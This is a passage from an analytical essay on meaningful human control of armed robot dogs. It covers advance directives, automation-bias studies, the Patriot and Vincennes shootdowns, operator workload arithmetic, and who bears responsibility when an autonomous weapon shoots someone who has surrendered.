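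Whether a robot meets these two conditions does not depend simply on whether a human is in the loop. A robot can fail both even if its operator approves every shot, while an autonomous robot could in principle meet them if it reliably held its fire when people surrendered and a well-informed commander answered for its use. An attack that meets both conditions can still be wrong, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad goals.

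According to this account, engineers may need a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond to the facts, but it gives no number. This is its main weakness, because two armies could both claim to satisfy tracking with software of very different quality.

### Orders set beforehand

Hepworth and colleagues argue that control is the wrong goal for autonomous machines because it assumes close supervision. They say an enemy can defeat such supervision by jamming the link, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They prefer "meaningful human command", which is modelled on mission command. In mission command, a practice in many Western armies, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. A commander would give the robot an aim, limits and instructions on when to report back, and the robot would act by itself within those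 limits.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) had already used the phrase for a related idea, borrowed from medicine. In an advance care directive, patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons. Commanders would work through possible situations in simulation, slowing down events too fast to follow and speeding up those too slow to hold their attention. They would then specify what the machine may do and who is responsible for it.

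Giving a directive in advance has an advantage over a rushed approval, because people can consult lawyers and engineers and change their minds. But the comparison with medicine is weak in one important respect, because a patient agrees to a directive about their own treatment, while a commander's directive governs what a robot does to somebody else.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with an invented mission in which an unarmed ground vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to ask for guidance if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the road, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, so it takes the detour anyway because saving the soldier's life is the main aim. The commander approves the detour when the link returns.

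The vehicle's choice was sensible, but the same kind of choice would be worrying in an armed robot. A robot ordered to fight in only one street might lose its signal and follow a fighter into the next street, calculating that this served the commander's aim. The commander could not undo a wrong shot by disapproving of it later. An army could reduce this danger by separating the limits that the robot may relax from those it may never relax, such as the area in which it can fire.

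People can give a robot its orders in advance or approve its actions on the spot. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call these "prior control" and "realtime control". People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about what the robot will meet, while people who decide on the spot know more but have less time. The researchers recommend making as many decisions as possible early and using realtime control for late changes.

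Orders set beforehand would work well for a robot dog when the rules concern places and times, such as never firing into a school. They work much worse for surrender, which can happen at any moment. They are therefore a useful addition to human approval of each shot at a person, but a poor substitute for it.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After practice, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right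 or wrong at random.

People who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by its advice. They changed their answers up to 29% of the time, compared with 19% for those least familiar with AI and 22% for those most familiar. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures measure influence rather than error.

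In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 8.3% of cases and the civilians in about 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

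This is encouraging for armies, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain part of it. But the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers looking at pictures of aircraft, and they were not under fire. They gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator whose robot suggests targets sees the software's answer first and has less chance to form an independent opinion.

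The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would mean that excessive distrust was far more common than excessive trust. That figure is hard to accept as it stands, because it is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. It seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

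The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, whether a person or a program, had been tested extensively. This is reasonable if the description is true, but an exaggerated sales claim could make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Better software may therefore produce fewer wrong targets while making operators less likely to notice the ones that remain.

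#### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known military accidents of this kind happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot can run largely automatically, and its manufacturer described it as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

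The Tornado was returning to base on 23 March when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the battery fired under its self-defence rules. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it has a strong reason not to spend time questioning the classification.

Nobody has found a single cause for the Tornado shoot-down. Aviation Week's *Tornado shoot-down lesson* reports that a prime cause was a failure in the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. It adds that investigators warned crews never to become "overly reliant" on their machines. In a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, described a complex mix of human and machine failures.

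The laboratory's own 2004 review criticised the designers as well as the crews. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, it found that the designers had automated functions without enough regard for the effect on operators, who were left with whatever tasks had not been automated. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The same could happen with a robot dog if engineers automate detection, identification and tracking, then add an approval button because a policy requires one.

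Training alone may not overcome automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that system interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The paper also compares Patriot with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system to show how an organisation's policies and procedures can affect the bias.

The opposite failure occurred in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which used the AEGIS system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Operators therefore need to learn when the software is likely to be wrong, rather than simply to distrust it.

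#### Approval times in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Israel's use in the Gaza war of Lavender, software that searched databases for suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers said some of them had spent about 20 seconds deciding whether to approve each target it proposed, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

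Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. The approval times are disputed, so 20 seconds is not an established average.

If commanders instead set a low threshold for treating someone as a militant, they have made much of the decision before an analyst sees a name. An analyst could spend ten minutes carefully applying that threshold and still approve an attack on the wrong person. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that staff may be following procedure when they trust a program more than its accuracy justifies, and they blame senior leaders for this rather than the operator's bias.

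#### How much difference the operator makes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure a person's contribution to an outcome. The measure is based, roughly, on how uncertain the outcome remains once we know what the automation detected and recommended. If an operator accepts every recommendation, the recommendation alone predicts whether the weapon fires, so the operator's contribution is zero. The contribution grows as the outcome depends more on what the operator sees and decides independently.

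They find that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and conclude that broad promises to keep humans in the loop can mislead. A low share does not always mean that operators are careless, because following the software may be sensible if it is more accurate than the operator. But the operator then adds little protection.

The model assumes that the behaviour of the person and the machine does not change over time and that the army knows how well each performs, which it rarely would in a new battle. The model also measures causal influence rather than duty. An operator who stops looking at the screen has less influence on the result, even though they are more to blame for it.

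### The Dutch robot-dog study

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO used an imagined robot dog to find out what soldiers would need to feel in control. It resembled Boston Dynamics' Spot and had cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. They gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. They left it unarmed because the Dutch defence ministry did not envisage using armed ones.

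In the fictional scenario, an explosion damages a block of flats in a country troubled by a separatist group. One team has to rescue victims while another secretly looks for the attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. The robots work out of the soldiers' sight, search a house partly by themselves, help decide which victims need treatment first, and lose their network connection.

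Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality, walking through it on a treadmill. A week later they returned for a workshop on what they valued in such an operation. The researchers turned many of their comments into requirements for the next version of the design:

| What the soldiers or researchers noticed | Resulting requirement or suggestion |
|---|---|
| Approving many of a robot's activities would create too much work | Limit communication with the operator, for instance by giving more instructions beforehand |
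| Soldiers felt less in control when they did not know what an unseen robot was doing | Show its location and activities |
| Missions rarely go entirely to plan | Prepare "what-if" instructions that the robot can follow when things change |
| A robot cannot arrest anyone, and its presence warns the enemy that soldiers are near | Keep soldiers close to the robot |
| A robot may not be quiet enough for a covert operation | Do not use it where silence is essential |

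The soldiers also found it hard to be sure that a robot they could see was not hostile. They pointed out that a camera 70 cm above the ground could miss victims or objects that a standing person would see from 180 cm. They wanted robots to have a supporting role and people to remain responsible.

The study had only eight participants and an imaginary robot, so it cannot show how often operators would make mistakes. But it did find that the soldiers considered control important yet did not want to approve everything the robot did, a conflict that the phrase "human in the loop" hides. Arming the robot would make this conflict worse, because routine requests about doors and routes would compete with the decisions that most need a person's attention. A designer could let the robot handle its own movement and save the operator's attention for decisions about shooting at people.

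Van Diggelen and colleagues also suggest limiting where armed ground robots may act autonomously, for example by allowing autonomy on open battlefields but not in towns, where civilians are more likely to be. This rule is sensible for autonomous fire, but under it robot dogs would gain little from autonomy in the places where legs help most.

### Eight robots and fifteen seconds

An invented example illustrates the soldiers' worry about workload. If one operator supervises eight robot dogs in a town, and each robot nominates a target every two minutes, the operator has on average 15 seconds for each nomination.

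In that time the operator has to open the right robot's video, work out which way it is facing, find the person, check their hands, look at what is behind them and decide. They have no time left to watch the other seven robots. More generally, if *n* robots each nominate a target every *T* seconds, the operator has *T*/*n* seconds per decision. The operator could supervise only four robots if each decision took 30 seconds, or two if it took a minute.

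Fifteen seconds is only the average gap between nominations, which will not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, the next will come within 15 seconds about 63% of the time and within 5 seconds about 28% of the time. They could bunch even more if several robots enter the same square and detect the same people.

If robots nominate four targets a minute and the operator needs 20 seconds to decide on each, the operator can handle only three a minute, so ten are waiting after ten minutes. Deciding on those ten takes 200 seconds, by which time the next person nominated may have walked away or surrendered. The robots could safely cancel old requests, but soldiers who depend on the robots for protection would press the operator to approve targets faster.

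Armies also have a strong incentive to get more decisions from each person. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit with 20 people using Maven, a military AI system, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This shows how much of the work software can take over, though not that the 20 people judged carelessly. Devitt lists responsibility for many systems acting at once among the main unsolved problems, and suggests working out before an operation what a group of systems may do.

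#### What happens to the 49 wrong flags

In the previous section's invented town, the software correctly flagged 19 fighters and wrongly flagged 49 civilians. At 15 seconds each, an operator would need 17 minutes to review all 68 people. In the table, the operator always approves all 19 fighters, and only the number of civilians the operator recognises and rejects varies.

| Share of wrong flags the operator catches | Civilians approved as targets | Fighters approved | Share of approved targets who are civilians |
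|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 19 | 72% |
| 50% | 24 or 25 | 19 | 56% |
| 90% | About 5 | 19 | 21% |
| 98% | 1 | 19 | 5% |

An operator who catches 90% of the mistakes saves 44 people. That is much better than letting the robots fire alone, but about one in five approved targets is still a civilian. An operator who catches half of the mistakes approves more civilians than fighters.

The cadets' 8.3% counts only those who switched from a different answer to match the software's wrong advice. It leaves out any cadet who had independently made the same mistake, so a catch rate of nearly 92% would be an overestimate.

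The civilians the software flags in the town are also harder for the operator to recognize than civilians chosen at random, because the software has already passed over most of the obvious ones. It flags those who look most like fighters, such as a man with a long pipe. The operator sees them through the same low camera, so whatever caused the software's mistake may also mislead the operator. A view from a drone could help more than looking at the same picture again.

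Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best designs make people question the software's answer and check it independently. For example, a robot's controls could ask the operator what a person in view is holding before showing the software's label. An army could also insert known false targets into exercises to measure how many each operator catches, and how fast operators can work before they start to catch fewer. Both measures would slow the operator down or require more staff, so they conflict with one of the main reasons for automating the robots.

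### Who answers for the shooting of a surrendering soldier

Suppose an enemy soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and a robot dog shoots him. Knowingly killing someone who has surrendered is a war crime. Who could be held responsible depends on what each person involved did and could have known.

| The person's part | What an investigator would ask | Who else might be responsible |
|---|---|---|
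| Aimed and fired | Did the operator see the surrender and fire anyway? | A commander who ordered or tolerated such shootings |
| Approved the software's target | Did the picture show the raised hands, and was there time to look? | Whoever set the workload or concealed the error rate |
| Failed to stop the robot | Could a stop command have reached it in time? | Whoever chose the delay and authorised this mode |
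| Only activated it | Did the commander know that it might not recognise surrender? | The officials who approved it and the engineers who tested it |

The case of the operator who aimed and fired is the simplest, because the operator made the decision. If a poor picture hid the soldier's hands, the shooting may have been a reasonable mistake.

An operator who approved the target is easy to identify but may be the wrong person to blame. They might have had 15 seconds to judge a blurred image that the software had labelled with high confidence. Researchers call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for an accident that the system gave them little chance to prevent. An operator who had three seconds to press a stop button and didn't is at even greater risk of being blamed unfairly.

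Tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions can give a fairer answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft have automatic systems for avoiding collisions. Before flying, pilots should check, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Similarly, a commander who assigns eight robots to one operator should first find out whether anyone can supervise eight properly. A commander who ignores warnings that this is impossible bears much of the responsibility for a rushed approval.

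#### The responsibility gap

The hardest case is when a person does nothing more than activate the robot. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, then considers each candidate for that responsibility.

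The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the weapon's limits, or if the weapon acted on something it learned later. The commander cannot fairly be blamed for choices that no person controlled or could predict. The machine chose the target, but nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but are too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is wrong if none of them can be held responsible for the death.

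Hepworth and colleagues reply that human responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use. People do choose to build, approve and deploy these machines, but this does not fully answer Sparrow. If 30 people each made a small, reasonable decision, it may be impossible to say that any of them did something bad enough to deserve blame for the death. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

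#### Command responsibility

A stronger reply is that a written directive would make it harder for commanders to say later that they had not foreseen a particular danger, especially if the simulations had shown it. The usual conditions for blame, as Devitt sets them out, are that the person acted freely, had the knowledge and ability to decide, and could reasonably foresee the consequences.

The doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law can also make commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This would apply to a commander who learned that operators were approving shots at surrendering soldiers and did nothing. The doctrine fits an autonomous robot less well because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot cannot commit one.

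Prosecutors would instead have to focus on the commander's decision to activate the robot. A commander who activated it intending it to kill people who had surrendered would clearly be committing a crime. One who knowingly took a serious risk of this would be reckless, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness might not be enough to convict there. A state could close part of this gap by making reckless use of an autonomous weapon a crime in its own law.

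Sparrow's argument is weakest for robots whose faults are well known. No public test shows that an armed robot dog can reliably recognise surrender, so a commander who let one fire by itself among soldiers who might give up could foresee that it might kill someone who was surrendering. The argument becomes stronger as the software improves. If extensive tests showed that a robot recognised surrender 999 times in 1,000, a commander might reasonably trust it, and the rare wrongful death might be nobody's fault. Such a death would resemble a fatal malfunction in an ordinary missile, and people do not usually see that as a reason to ban missiles.

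A rule that the commander is always guilty would formally remove the gap, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that responsibility without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. It could still be reasonable to remove the commander from the post or make the army pay compensation, since neither requires a criminal conviction.

#### State responsibility

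States are responsible under international law for violations by their armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The dead soldier's country could demand an explanation and compensation without proving whether the operator, the commander or a programmer was at fault. This liability also gives a government a financial reason to test its robots properly.

In 1996, eight years after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability. The case shows that state responsibility is more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding who deserves blame, which is Sparrow's question. State responsibility also depends on another government being willing and able to press the claim.

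All these forms of responsibility need evidence. The UN group's text no longer requires traceability, but an army could still record how long each picture was on the operator's screen and which mode the robot was in. It could then let independent investigators examine the records. If a log showed that an operator approved 40 targets in a row in about two seconds each, that would be strong evidence that nobody was really checking them.
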